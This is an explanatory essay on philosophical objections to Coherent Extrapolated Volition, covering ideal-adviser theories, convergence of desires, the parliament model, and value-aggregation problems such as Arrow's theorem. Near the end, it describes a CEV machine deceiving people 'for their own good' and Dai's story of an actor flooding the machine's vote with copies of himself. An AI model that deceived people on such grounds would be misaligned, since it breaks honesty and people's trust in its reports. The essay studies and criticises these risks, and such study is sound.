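Each life is then as it would be for Ines, but the adviser still has to compare them afterwards. Suppose that, while living each life, it would have rated the island 9 out of 10 and the city 7. When both memories return, its contentment on the island looks to it like ignorance, so it rates the island 4 and the city 8. Its preference has reversed, although neither life has changed. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be so unlike living it that the adviser can't judge that life properly.

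One remedy is to make the adviser keep the ratings it gave at the time, but the islander and the cellist had different standards, and a life rated 9 by someone who expects little may not be better than one rated 7 by someone who expects a great deal. In a comment on Muehlhauser and crazy88's post, Yudkowsky gave another reason to distrust such ratings. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he did not want a machine to treat that as a reason to give him any. He preferred that it judge the possible lives by his current values, including how much he now cared about satisfying desires he might acquire later. This avoids the heroin problem but favours whichever values a person starts with, which in Ines's case are an islander's.

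Sobel also suspected that living and forgetting so many lives would drive the adviser mad. A designer could require the adviser to stay sane, but perhaps only a mind quite unlike Ines's could do that, and such a mind would have little claim to speak for her.

In a 2006 master's thesis on how good a life feels from the inside, Stephen Campbell thought critics like Sobel demanded too much precision. His ideal adviser compares lives two at a time and awards points, which gives a rough ranking even when some pairs are too close to call. People rank ice cream flavours this way even though they can't taste two at once. The method suits Campbell's purpose because he wanted to rank lives only by how satisfying they feel. But if Ines also cares about other things, such as whether she understood the world she lived in, the choice of a point of view matters again.

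Gwern also objected that Sobel's argument, as he reconstructed it, requires an adviser that never errs, a standard no moral system could meet. For example, a utilitarian might find a bomb that will destroy the planet if a certain computer program ever stops running, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. If an adviser may sometimes be wrong, it can work with incomplete information and occasionally contradict itself.

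Another reader thought it absurd to say that nobody can judge lives at all. If Alice spends her only day of life reading a good book, and Bob spends his whole life being beaten up by angry baboons, Alice clearly has the better life. Someone replied that it is also easy to see that a program consisting only of the word "halt" will stop, but this does not solve the problem for programs in general. Both were right, so an extrapolation could safely steer Ines away from a life like Bob's and still not give her reliable advice about the ship.

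### Too many voices

Sobel's "too many voices" objection applies even if an adviser survives its education. People's outlooks change with age, so Ines at twenty, forty and seventy would each produce a different adviser, and the three might disagree. Choosing one looks arbitrary. Combining their views requires a rule for weighing one adviser's preferences against another's, much as economists need a rule for comparing the welfare of different people. Anyone who expects the advisers to agree must explain why they would.

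One reader of *Against utilitarianism* did not see the advisers' disagreement as a problem. A good account of well-being might leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. If about half of Ines's advisers recommend the island and half the city, perhaps neither life is better for her.

This suits CEV better than a complete theory of well-being, because Yudkowsky's machine was already meant to be less likely to act where a person's wishes are unpredictable. If it found Ines's advisers evenly divided, it could leave the choice to her. Such a machine would be useful only if extrapolated people have many wishes that don't depend on when or how it extrapolates them. They probably want to avoid being poisoned, whatever their age. Nobody knows how many of their other wishes would be as stable.

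### Better off dead

Sobel's last objection in the 1994 paper was that the adviser might conclude that Ines would be better off dead. After experiencing something close to perfection, it might see her ordinary life as people see the prospect of severe brain damage. Sobel accepted that death is sometimes good for a person, but he worried that the adviser would reach this verdict by comparing her life with its own, and not because her life was bad.

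Yudkowsky traced the problem to a bias. Psychologists have found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and that a loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100 on some scale and Ines's is worth 60. The adviser sees a loss of 40 and weighs it as at least 80, while Ines sees a gain of 10 because she was at 50 last year. Yudkowsky pointed out that such judgements are inconsistent anyway, because experimenters can manipulate people into preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A machine would have to replace them with judgements of the outcomes themselves just to get consistent preferences. The adviser would also have an accurate model of Ines, so it would know that she enjoys her life.

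This is a good answer to Sobel's objection as he stated it, because it removes the comparison that distorted the verdict. But the adviser's values may also have changed. If it has come to think a life without great art is hardly worth living, it can pity Ines even while knowing exactly how happy she is.

Another commenter thought the adviser would recommend raising Ines to its own level instead of killing her, since whatever process created the adviser could be repeated on her. Ines would survive, but her present self, a boatbuilder who wants to marry her neighbour, might not recognise the woman who replaced her.

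### Rosati on why anyone should listen

Rosati asked what gives the adviser its authority. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explained her view that a person's good must connect with something the person cares about. To understand all of someone's options, an adviser may need feelings that the person lacks. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends their faults. Her adviser must feel some empathy with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable she makes them, and may therefore want her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what this adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would like her to.

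Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wish to be gives the woman's adviser extra authority if she wishes she were kinder, but not if she is proud of her bluntness. His measure of distance is more useful here because it makes the machine slower to impose wishes she could not understand.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, defended a stricter limit while criticising Railton's theory. A fully informed self can't reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me. It must therefore consider how I could rationally come to have the desire, which depends on what it could reliably tell me. Under this limit, CEV would let Ines's adviser recommend the cello only if it could give her good enough reasons on the island. This would protect her from benefits she couldn't understand, but the machine would have to give up much of the moral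 progress that CEV's supporters hope for, because some of it might take generations of education to explain.

Norlin noted that whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes is an empirical question, and was unsure whether the chocolate pie was a good comparison. It probably isn't when the adviser differs from the person only in what it knows. Most people would put down a drink if they learned that a fully informed version of themselves would refuse it.

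Rosati then argued that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent. Trying licorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing whether to develop certain feelings or stifle them. A normal person can fully appreciate only one of these lives. An adviser who could appreciate both would need a character so changeable that the adviser would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

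Norlin thought Rosati had shown that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also pointed out that her argument applies only to an adviser who knows everything about the options, and that she might accept a theory based on what people would want if they knew as much as they are capable of knowing. CEV can use this reply because its 2004 definition requires only that people "knew more". Muehlhauser and his co-author also noted that an extrapolated person is what someone would become after certain changes, and need not be ideal in any way. However, the later definition on Arbital has people know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does, which brings back the kind of adviser Rosati criticized.

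### Would informed people want the same things?

A machine that could extrapolate everyone would still need their wishes to converge. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith held that there are reasons for action only if all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires, and that people can have some confidence that they would. Smith's fully rational agents have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. They deliberate correctly, aren't depressed or apathetic, and want their desires to be coherent and justified. Yudkowsky describes extrapolated people similarly, except that they also think faster.

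Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, rejected both claims, beginning with what convergence means. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same state of the world. If you want it for yourself and I want it for myself, we have the same kind of desire, but our desires conflict. Smith meant the second sort of agreement. That would not be enough for CEV, because if everyone wanted only their own pleasure, Smith would count it as perfect convergence, yet it would leave the machine only disputes to settle.

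Agreement can also be more or less specific. Two people may both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* played very loud, or may agree only that they want to hear music. Sobel thought that some very general agreement could probably always be found, such as that everyone wants to live a good life, but that it would be uninteresting and would not settle any moral question. He worried that Smith could answer every apparent disagreement by describing what people want in more general terms. Such general agreement would also give a machine little guidance.

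#### Tastes and ideals

Matters of taste seem to be an easy counterexample, since no amount of information will make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith replied that a preference is part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar. Rational agents could therefore differ in their tastes and still agree about what each of them should do.

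Sobel thought this reply was clever, but it doesn't work for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard called ideals. Gibbard disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. He was also against cruelty, and wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. For full convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree on the ideals. Not all ideals are moral. Some people want to dress fashionably even when they don't feel like it, and regard this as part of who they are without thinking that people who dress shabbily are irrational or immoral. For Smith to be right, rational reflection would have to eliminate all such personal ideals or make everyone share them.

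CEV could tolerate many of these differences. A machine can let one person dress well and another badly, just as it can serve both beer and wine. But it can't accommodate both sides when people disagree about how everybody should live, as when some believe that nobody should eat meat.

#### What past agreement proves

Smith's main evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and has ended disputes that once seemed hopeless. Sobel answered that much of the historical argument that produced agreement was full of factual and logical mistakes. Much of it was aimed at people who were badly placed to object, or who already shared the speaker's education and moral vocabulary, and some speakers were persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their case. Much of it also relied on religious authority, which Smith did not expect informed people to accept as a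 basis for morality. To support his prediction, Smith needed cases in which facts and logic had led radically different cultures to agree.

Sobel showed only that Smith had no good grounds for expecting people to agree, not that they would disagree. Hubin gave further reasons for pessimism about agreement in *Converging on values* (1999), another reply to Smith in the same journal. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejected his book's account of how people can criticise one another's basic desires and looked for a better one in the nature of agency.

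CEV requires less agreement than Smith's claim, which covered every possible rational agent. Sobel remarked that agreement among actual humans would not satisfy that claim, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". CEV covers only humans, who already have much in common. According to Arbital, it also needs only most of them to agree, and only on some things, so nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips while still disagreeing about pizza toppings.

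Even so, Sobel's point about evidence applies fully to CEV, because Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting coherence were no better than Smith's. It also raises a doubt about the clause "had grown up farther together". If billions of simulated people spend centuries talking to one another, they may come to agree because some are charming or have the best slogans. The machine would then treat this agreement as convergence and act on it. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify which influences count as good reasons, which people also disagree about.

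Sobel's objection to Smith's other claim is more favorable to CEV. He rejected as incredible the idea that nobody has a reason to avoid pain unless all rational agents agree on everything. On his view, a person who likes chocolate has a reason to choose it, whatever others want. If Sobel is right, a machine would have no common goal without convergence, but each person's wishes would still matter.

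### Personal CEV and a parliament of selves

"Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" addresses Sobel's 1994 objections. Muehlhauser wrote it with crazy88, who is listed as Williamson on MIRI's 2013 version. They described their aims as modest and mainly wanted to relate CEV to mainstream moral philosophy. Their argument concerns Personal CEV, which extrapolates the volition of one individual. They thought Global CEV, which extrapolates the volition of humanity, might partly depend on it.

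Muehlhauser and Williamson conceded that all four of Sobel's objections appear to threaten Personal CEV, but thought the seriousness of the threat would depend on how the machine extrapolates. They borrowed an idea from Nick Bostrom, who had suggested in 2009 that people unsure which moral theory is right might imagine a parliament of delegates from the different theories. In their proposal, the machine simulates many versions of one person, starting from different ages and following different paths through life, so that no version has to live more than one life. It appoints some of these versions to a parliament, where they vote and make trades.

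They claimed that this avoids the problem of too many voices, since voting and trading turn the many voices into one decision. But that decision depends heavily on how the delegates are chosen. Suppose a machine simulates twenty versions of Ines, each of whom votes for the life she has led. If half of them stayed on the island, the vote is tied. But there may be only one way to stay and nine ways to leave, because on the mainland she could become a nurse or a sailor as easily as a cellist. If the machine instead appoints two delegates for each kind of life, the vote is 18 to 2 for leaving. Neither result measures how good the lives are, and the arbitrary choice that Sobel complained about remains in the selection of delegates.

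Muehlhauser and Williamson saw part of this problem. They noted that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, insane delegates might control a parliament chosen at random. A machine could exclude those delegates only if it had some other standard of good judgement.

Letting delegates trade improves on a simple vote. The mainland delegates might win over the islanders by promising that Ines will spend every summer on the island. But no delegate has lived that way, so none of them knows whether Ines would enjoy it.

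Muehlhauser and Williamson also claimed that the parliament is immune to the objections about recollection and madness because it doesn't use amnesia. That is true, but Sobel introduced amnesia so that one mind could know all the lives at first hand. The parliament has no such mind, and its delegates know one another's lives only by report. The cellist, for example, may think of the boatbuilder's island as a prison. Muehlhauser and Williamson admitted that delegates could therefore misjudge their own lives as well as other people's. They accepted that this might be fatal to a theory of what is good for a person, but hoped that a machine wouldn't have to meet as high a standard.

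They did not claim to have answered the "better off dead" objection, which they thought probably keeps its original force. A delegate who has lived a magnificent life can still despise the actual Ines, although it would now need other delegates' votes to act on that. Yudkowsky's proposal to correct for gains and losses addresses this objection better than the parliament does. He was otherwise enthusiastic about the parliament and called it the best model yet for handling many voices.

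Some readers were less impressed. One asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as a final solution to conflicts between people. Shmi, the commenter who distrusted circular arguments, suggested setting the standards in advance, such as a weighted average of long life, happiness and influence, and scoring each simulated life against them. Another reader replied that anyone who already had such a formula would not need the simulations.

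Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledged that the parliament also makes simulation riskier. If detailed simulations of people are conscious, as Chalmers thought, the machine would create twenty conscious women to advise one woman.

Muehlhauser and Williamson concluded that a parliamentary model which avoids at least three of Sobel's objections gives reason to expect that researchers will find other promising models. Their conclusion is less convincing because the parliament mostly replaces the problems Sobel raised with the problem of choosing delegates and a lower standard of accuracy.

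### Accurate about what?

The lower standard is the most important part of their reply, and it depends on their view that extrapolation is a way of finding out what is good for Ines, not a definition of it. An argument in the philosopher David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) supports them up to a point. Enoch observed that it makes sense to put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct and the batteries would not matter. Enoch argued that philosophers who think desires create value have no such reason to improve the desires before consulting them. Muehlhauser and Williamson do have a reason, because they think extrapolation, like a watch, measures something that doesn't depend on the result.

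But if extrapolation only measures what is good for Ines, something else must make it good, and Muehlhauser and Williamson didn't say what. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* fills this gap by identifying what is right, for each person at a single moment, with the result of extrapolating that person. This also partly answers the problem of too many voices, since it fixes the starting point. However, it turns extrapolation back into a definition, and Sobel's objections apply to definitions. Yudkowsky's chess program could approximate perfect play because perfect play is clearly defined. If Sobel is right, perfect advice is not clearly defined, so a machine can't approximate it.

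This matters less in easy cases. Almost any method of extrapolation implies that someone should not drink bleach, and a machine that acted only where the methods agree would not need to know which of them is correct. But it would not act in the case of the ship, where the methods disagree.

Sobel himself later defended consulting informed desires. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he answered Enoch that information shows people what they are really choosing. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, so the marriage she wants is not the one she would get. Someone who has never wanted to taste pineapple may love it. Careful ice cream tests have people cleanse their palates between flavours so that they experience each one accurately, and the testers have no particular winner in mind. Sobel's reply gives a reason for a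 machine to correct Ines's mistakes about the mainland, but it doesn't explain how anyone could clear away the effects of living one whole life before experiencing another.

Some of these questions now arise for more ordinary machines, such as personalised AI advisers. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discussed theoretical and practical challenges for these advisers in connection with aspiration and akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgement. Such an adviser may have to decide whether to serve the person its user is now or the person she hopes to become. Rosati's question about authority is less pressing when a machine only gives advice, because Ines can hear the advice and still stay on the island. A superintelligence running CEV would act on its conclusion, and Ines could overrule it only if it had predicted that she would want that power.

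## Combining the values of many people

Even if a machine could reliably extrapolate each person's values, it would still have to make one decision for billions of people who disagree. Yudkowsky's correction to his 2004 essay left CEV without a settled rule for doing so. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who proposed the AI Nanny, thought extrapolation was too uncertain and suggested a machine combine people's values more or less as they are.

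### Coherent aggregated volition

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) retold Yudkowsky's story about Fred, who wants to kill Steve, as a story about marriage. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy. A machine looks into his mind and finds that he disapproves of marrying for sex appeal, hopes to outgrow lust, and is really drawn to Susie because she reminds him of his mother. It predicts that a better Fred would be disgusted by the marriage, and concludes that Fred's volition does not include it. Most readers are glad when this reasoning saves Steve in the original, but Goertzel expected them to be very wary of a machine that applied it to their own weddings.

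Yudkowsky's machine would not have to stop the wedding, since people might, on reflection, wish to make such mistakes for themselves. But Goertzel also doubted, much as Sobel had, that there is a single better version of Fred to consult. Fred could become many different people, depending on what happens to him and on chaotic processes in his mind, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself.

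Coherent aggregated volition (CAV) keeps CEV's plan of taking a machine's goals from people instead of from a list, and it keeps the search for coherence. It drops the extrapolation. Goertzel described each person by a "gobs", or goal and belief set, because many goals make sense only alongside certain beliefs. The machine looks for a single gobs that is logically consistent, compact, similar on average to the ones people actually hold, and well supported by evidence where it contains beliefs. One way to do this would be to maximise

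score = a × consistency + b × compactness + c × average similarity + d × evidence,

but Goertzel left open the weights, and even whether to use weights at all.

Goertzel also left open the kind of average, which can greatly change the result. Suppose the only question is how much of a country to leave as wilderness, and two people want none while a third wants 90 per cent. Minimizing the average distance from their three answers gives none, minimizing the average squared distance gives 30 per cent, and minimizing the largest distance gives 45 per cent. He called this freedom "a feature not a bug" and suspected that CEV would leave just as much open if anyone specified it in the same detail.

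Goertzel's main argument for CAV was that its result stays near what people value now. In experiments with a reasoning program, he had repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The final set was sometimes very far from the original, even when there was a consistent set close by. He feared that CEV might drift in the same way. That is a fair worry, although a large change in values is not always a fault, since people who came to reject slavery also moved a long way from where they began.

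An example from a later paper by Goertzel and Joel Pitt shows a drawback of staying close to present values. In it, Bob Jones often wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would leave out this wish because of his aspiration, while CAV would leave it out because few people share it and it fits badly with other human values. But if most people hated Martians, the wish would be close to the average, and CAV might keep it unless it rested on false beliefs or clashed with people's other values. Goertzel accepted that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side. He suggested that it could count only the goals and beliefs that people display in a reflective mood, which would exclude those of people in a rage.

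In the comments, Goertzel added that common human values are very similar to each other compared with all the values a mind could have. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that human ethics rests on any shared core, and rejects CEV partly for that reason. Even if Goertzel's comparison is right, it is not very reassuring, because two peoples with nearly identical values by that standard can still fight over the same city.

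Goertzel thought researchers could test CAV immediately on simple software agents, and might apply it to humanity within decades, once they could scan brains. The commenter Tim Tyler asked what would happen if intelligent machines came before the scanners. Goertzel replied that a machine disposed to please people might invent the scanners itself. Tyler objected that this assumed the problem was already solved.

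### From averages to blends

Readers took CAV to mean averaging people's views, which Goertzel said he had not intended. Goertzel and Pitt therefore renamed the idea coherent blended volition (CBV) in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. A blend combines the most essential parts of different views into something new, and the people concerned must agree that it includes enough of what matters to them.

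Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to blend their values themselves, using an approach modeled on a method that had helped opponents in South Africa find a peaceful way out of apartheid. In that method, people with conflicting views explore possible futures together in great detail, which builds trust and draws them away from slogans. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that internet technology could spread such conversations around the world, perhaps with an AI as moderator, though they admitted that Twitter and YouTube mostly encouraged the opposite.

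They preferred this to CEV partly because programmers could implement CEV in many ways, and choosing between them would take subtle judgements that nobody could make rigorous. They also saw no strong basis for expecting extrapolated wishes to converge, or the result to reflect human needs in a way humans could understand. And they thought tools for deep conversation would be much easier to build than software that extrapolates people.

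CBV deals with Rosati's question about authority better than CEV does, because people who have agreed to a blend have a reason to accept it. But Goertzel and Pitt did not explain what happens when someone refuses. If everyone has a veto, one group can block any agreement, and if a majority can overrule that group, CBV needs a voting rule after all.

### A vote that goes round in circles

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described a well-known difficulty with voting rules. Suppose three people, whose values have already been extrapolated, have to decide what to do with a valley.

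| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Forest | Farm | Town |
| Ben | Farm | Town | Forest |
| Cleo | Town | Forest | Farm |

Ada and Cleo prefer the forest to the farm, Ada and Ben prefer the farm to the town, and Ben and Cleo prefer the town to the forest. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so whatever the machine builds, a majority would rather have something else. If it holds two votes and the winner of the first goes on to the second, the order of the votes decides the result. The town wins if the first vote is between the forest and the farm, and the forest wins if the first vote is between the farm and the town.

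In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
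- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

With at least two people and three options, no procedure meets all of these conditions.

Awarding points, for example, avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. Say each person's best option gets 2 points, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. If three people rank forest, farm, town and two rank farm, town, forest, the farm beats the forest by 7 points to 6. If those two people then move the town to last place, the forest wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank the forest against the farm.

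CEV does not have to meet all of Arrow's conditions. If extrapolated wishes converge, the combinations of rankings that cause trouble may never arise. Yudkowsky's machine can also leave a question open, so it doesn't need a complete ranking. But if people disagree about most things, it will leave most questions open. Yudkowsky's remaining option was to count how strongly people want things, as he had proposed in 2004.

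### Looking for a common scale

The procedures in Arrow's theorem use only ordinal information, meaning how each person ranks the options. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) presents his theorem as a limit on what can be derived from rankings alone, and notes that the possible group rankings depend on what comparisons between people are available.

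Muehlhauser and Helm wrote in their footnote on neuroscience and combining preferences that Arrow's theorem is a severe problem only for ordinal preferences, and that brains encode preferences cardinally, as amounts. Writing as lukeprog on LessWrong, Muehlhauser had argued this at more length in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011). There he proposed action potentials per second, the rate at which neurons fire, as a natural unit for preferences.

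But numbers for each person are not enough. Suppose Priya values option X at 1 and option Y at 0, while Tom values X at 0 and Y at 0.8. The totals are 1 for X and 0.8 for Y, so the machine chooses X. Doubling all of Tom's numbers changes none of his choices, including those between gambles, because the proportions stay the same. But it raises Y's total to 1.6, so the machine chooses Y. Tom's numbers show how strong each of his preferences is compared with his others, but not whether he wants Y more than Priya wants X.

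A scientist could measure firing rates in both brains, but Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer, replied to Muehlhauser that it would be "morally indefensible" to combine people's preferences on whatever scale their brains happen to use. It is hard to see why faster-firing neurons should give Tom more influence. Muehlhauser answered that he did not know how to solve that problem. Another commenter pointed out that someone able to modify his own mind could multiply all his values by 100, which would give him far more say without changing his behavior. Scott Alexander worried that the neurons record what people want, while CEV should work from what they approve of. Firing rates are also a poor unit for extrapolation, because the neurons in a simulated brain that thinks faster would presumably fire more often.

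A machine could instead rescale each person's values so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. X and Y then tie with a total of 1 each. But suppose a new option Z appears, which Priya values at 0 and Tom values twice as much as Y. Tom's score for Z is 1 and his score for Y falls to 0.5, so X now beats Y by 1 to 0.5, although neither person has changed their mind about X or Y.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) cites Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler's 1977 proof that a version of Arrow's result also holds for cardinal preferences. Commenters pointed out that the proof treats Tom's original and doubled scales as the same, so it does not cover a machine that adds fixed numbers. The choice of one set of numbers over another would still need to be justified.

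Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that people could bid in an auction, each with an equal budget. They could pay to prevent outcomes as well as to bring them about, so removing an option could reasonably change the result, and he did not find Arrow's last condition morally compelling. Some economists have also relaxed it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) looks for the strongest conditions like Arrow's that can all be met when combining cardinal preferences, and lets the group's preferences depend on which options are available.

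Another LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues that a machine has little choice but to add. It relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that the machine and all the people rank gambles consistently, that the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, and that there is at least one pair of options on which everyone agrees. The machine must then maximise

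w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is a fixed weight. The theorem does not determine the weights, so it cannot choose between X and Y for Priya and Tom.

A commenter also doubted that a fair machine would behave this way. In the commenter's example, one agent wants the universe turned into paperclips, another wants it turned into staples, and each has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war over it. Both would accept a coin toss, which gives each a 50 per cent chance, but if either outcome were certain, the loser would prefer to fight. A machine of Harsanyi's kind values the coin toss at the average of the two outcomes, so it can never prefer the toss to both certain outcomes.

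Philosophers have tried to compare people by asking whether anyone would rather be Priya with X or Tom with Y. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, showed that this approach has its own problem related to Arrow's theorem. People can differ in these preferences too, so someone has to combine them. Greaves and Lederman recommended giving up Arrow's last condition.

### Dr. Evil's trillion votes

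Equal budgets and equal weights require the machine to count people. Dai had shown how this could go wrong in *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a short story set in 2045. The Singularity Institute is a week away from running CEV. Its rival, Dr. Evil, cannot build a superintelligence in time, but he can scan his brain and run copies of it on computers as "uploads". If uploads count as human, a trillion of them would leave everyone else with less than 1 per cent of the weight.

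Dr. Evil has storage for only a few hundred uploads, so he compresses them. A trillion identical files, once compressed, take up little more room than one. In case CEV counts identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a unique experience. The copies still have nearly everything in common, so the compressed archive just fits.

Extrapolation might defeat Dr. Evil's plan if he would become kinder with more knowledge and reflection. If he would not, Yudkowsky's rule about strength does not help, because the copies all want the same thing clearly and strongly.

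One reader suggested extrapolating all possible humans, so that copying an actual one would gain nothing. Dai answered that the designers would then need a definition of a human mind. If they defined it by closeness to a typical mind, whoever chose the typical mind would control the result. If they used the average of existing minds, Dr. Evil could shift the average with his copies. Another reader considered counting only people alive in some earlier year, such as 2000. But using 2000 favours groups that grew quickly during the twentieth century, and using 1900 has the same fault. Someone proposed ignoring deliberate changes in population, and someone else asked whether the machine should then add the descendants the Carthaginians would have had if Rome had not destroyed them.

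A person who copies himself could come to dominate CEV unintentionally. One commenter imagined a scientist who makes a trillion copies of himself to work on a hard problem and intends to merge them afterwards. If CEV started before the merge, his values would dominate the result. A designer could prevent some of this by fixing a list of people in advance, but would then have to justify the list.

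### Who counts, how to ask them and how to add them up

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, brought these problems together in a journal article, *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He treated CEV and bottom-up machine ethics as forms of social choice, which means deriving group decisions from individual views. He was surprised that writers on both had hardly discussed social choice, and found only a brief treatment in Tarleton's 2010 report. Muehlhauser and Helm had also touched on it in a footnote on Arrow's theorem. Baum argued that designers must settle questions of standing, measurement and aggregation before such a machine starts.

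Standing is the question of whose views count, which Bostrom also discusses in *Superintelligence*. Baum observed that excluding children under 15 would have left out about a quarter of humanity at the time. Excluding future generations could sacrifice a far larger population for the comfort of the present one. The choice can also determine who will exist. If the machine counts only present-day humans, and they would rather not become technologically enhanced "posthumans", posthumans may never exist.

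Measurement is the problem of finding out what people value. Baum cited a review of 41 studies of how much people care about the future. The yearly discount rates they found ranged from −6 per cent to infinity, partly because the studies used different methods. At −6 per cent, a benefit of 100 units in 50 years counts as about 2,200 units today, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing.

Extrapolation is supposed to remove such inconsistencies, but Baum doubted that it always improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar concluded by reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thought Benatar's views had probably been better before he reflected on them. He was also sceptical of Yudkowsky's clause about growing up together, because people in groups often conform and favour their own members, and philosophers have done much of their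 best work alone.

Baum argues that aggregation faces a problem besides Arrow's, because many people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. If one person absolutely opposes heavy pollution and another absolutely opposes limits on driving, a machine that measures how strongly people hold their values may give both positions infinite weight. It can cap the weights, but that misrepresents both people.

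Baum concluded that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because their choices determine how it does so. Even if CEV can correct its own starting rules, as Yudkowsky hoped, the original voters decide who joins them, just as men once voted on whether women could vote. Those men did extend the vote to women, so this limit does not make CEV pointless. Baum accepted that social choice can reduce the designers' influence, but he thought this was a weak reason to prefer it to a moral theory chosen in advance.

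The same problem now affects ordinary AI systems, which developers train on the judgements of many people who disagree. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, surveyed proofs that some current training methods violate desirable properties of aggregation. This supports Baum's view that every method of combining opinions contains moral assumptions, even if its designers don't notice them.

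*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes limiting what aggregation can decide. It criticises CEV as "volitional all the way down", because its only standard of correctness is what humanity would want. If a machine running CEV concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception, it would deceive people. The paper recommends a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which no extrapolated wish could override, and allows values to differ above it. Dr. Evil's copies could not vote this floor away. But the designers would impose honesty on everyone, including people who would still want the occasional kind lie after full reflection.

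## Kaj Sotala's critiques and the survey of proposals for safe AI

By 2012, people had argued about CEV in institute reports, blogs, forum threads and a few academic publications. Kaj Sotala, who had worked as a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, brought many of these arguments together in a survey of ways to make advanced AI safe. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) devotes only about a page to CEV and its variants, but in it they compared CEV with dozens of rival proposals and said which they thought most promising. Sotala seems not to have written a separate essay on CEV from 2010 to 2014, so this section relies on the survey for Sotala's objections, which Yampolskiy presumably shared.

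### From a forum draft to a physics journal

Sotala posted a draft written with Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser on LessWrong in November 2012 and asked for comments within a week. The three hoped to publish it in a sequel to Eden and colleagues' volume. Sotala said that the draft commented on the proposals from "an SI-ish point of view", meaning the Singularity Institute's. Sotala then hid the draft during revisions so as not to annoy future publishers.

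The institute, by then renamed MIRI, self-published the survey in 2013 as *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, with only Sotala and Yampolskiy as authors. The survey had 82 pages and more than 250 references, and MIRI's announcement said it was too long for a journal. In a blog post with the same title, Sotala wrote that he was prouder of the survey than of any earlier paper and that he had done "the vast majority" of the work.

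Physica Scripta, a journal that belongs to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and mostly publishes physics, eventually published the survey online on 19 December 2014, in a volume dated 2015. The mathematician Olle Häggström had organised the event that led to its publication. The list of references had grown to 314, and Muehlhauser now appeared in the acknowledgements for "extensive assistance throughout the writing process".

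The abstracts of the three versions divide the proposals in the same way, and none mentions CEV. The clearest change to the treatment of CEV was a correction made after publication. Part of the journal's reference list was in the wrong order, so the number beside Yudkowsky's definition of CEV led to his 2008 post about how fast an AI might grow. The number for the first of CEV's critics led to an essay Goertzel wrote in 2002, two years before CEV was proposed. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) corrected the list in May, in *Corrigendum*.

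### Where CEV falls among the proposals

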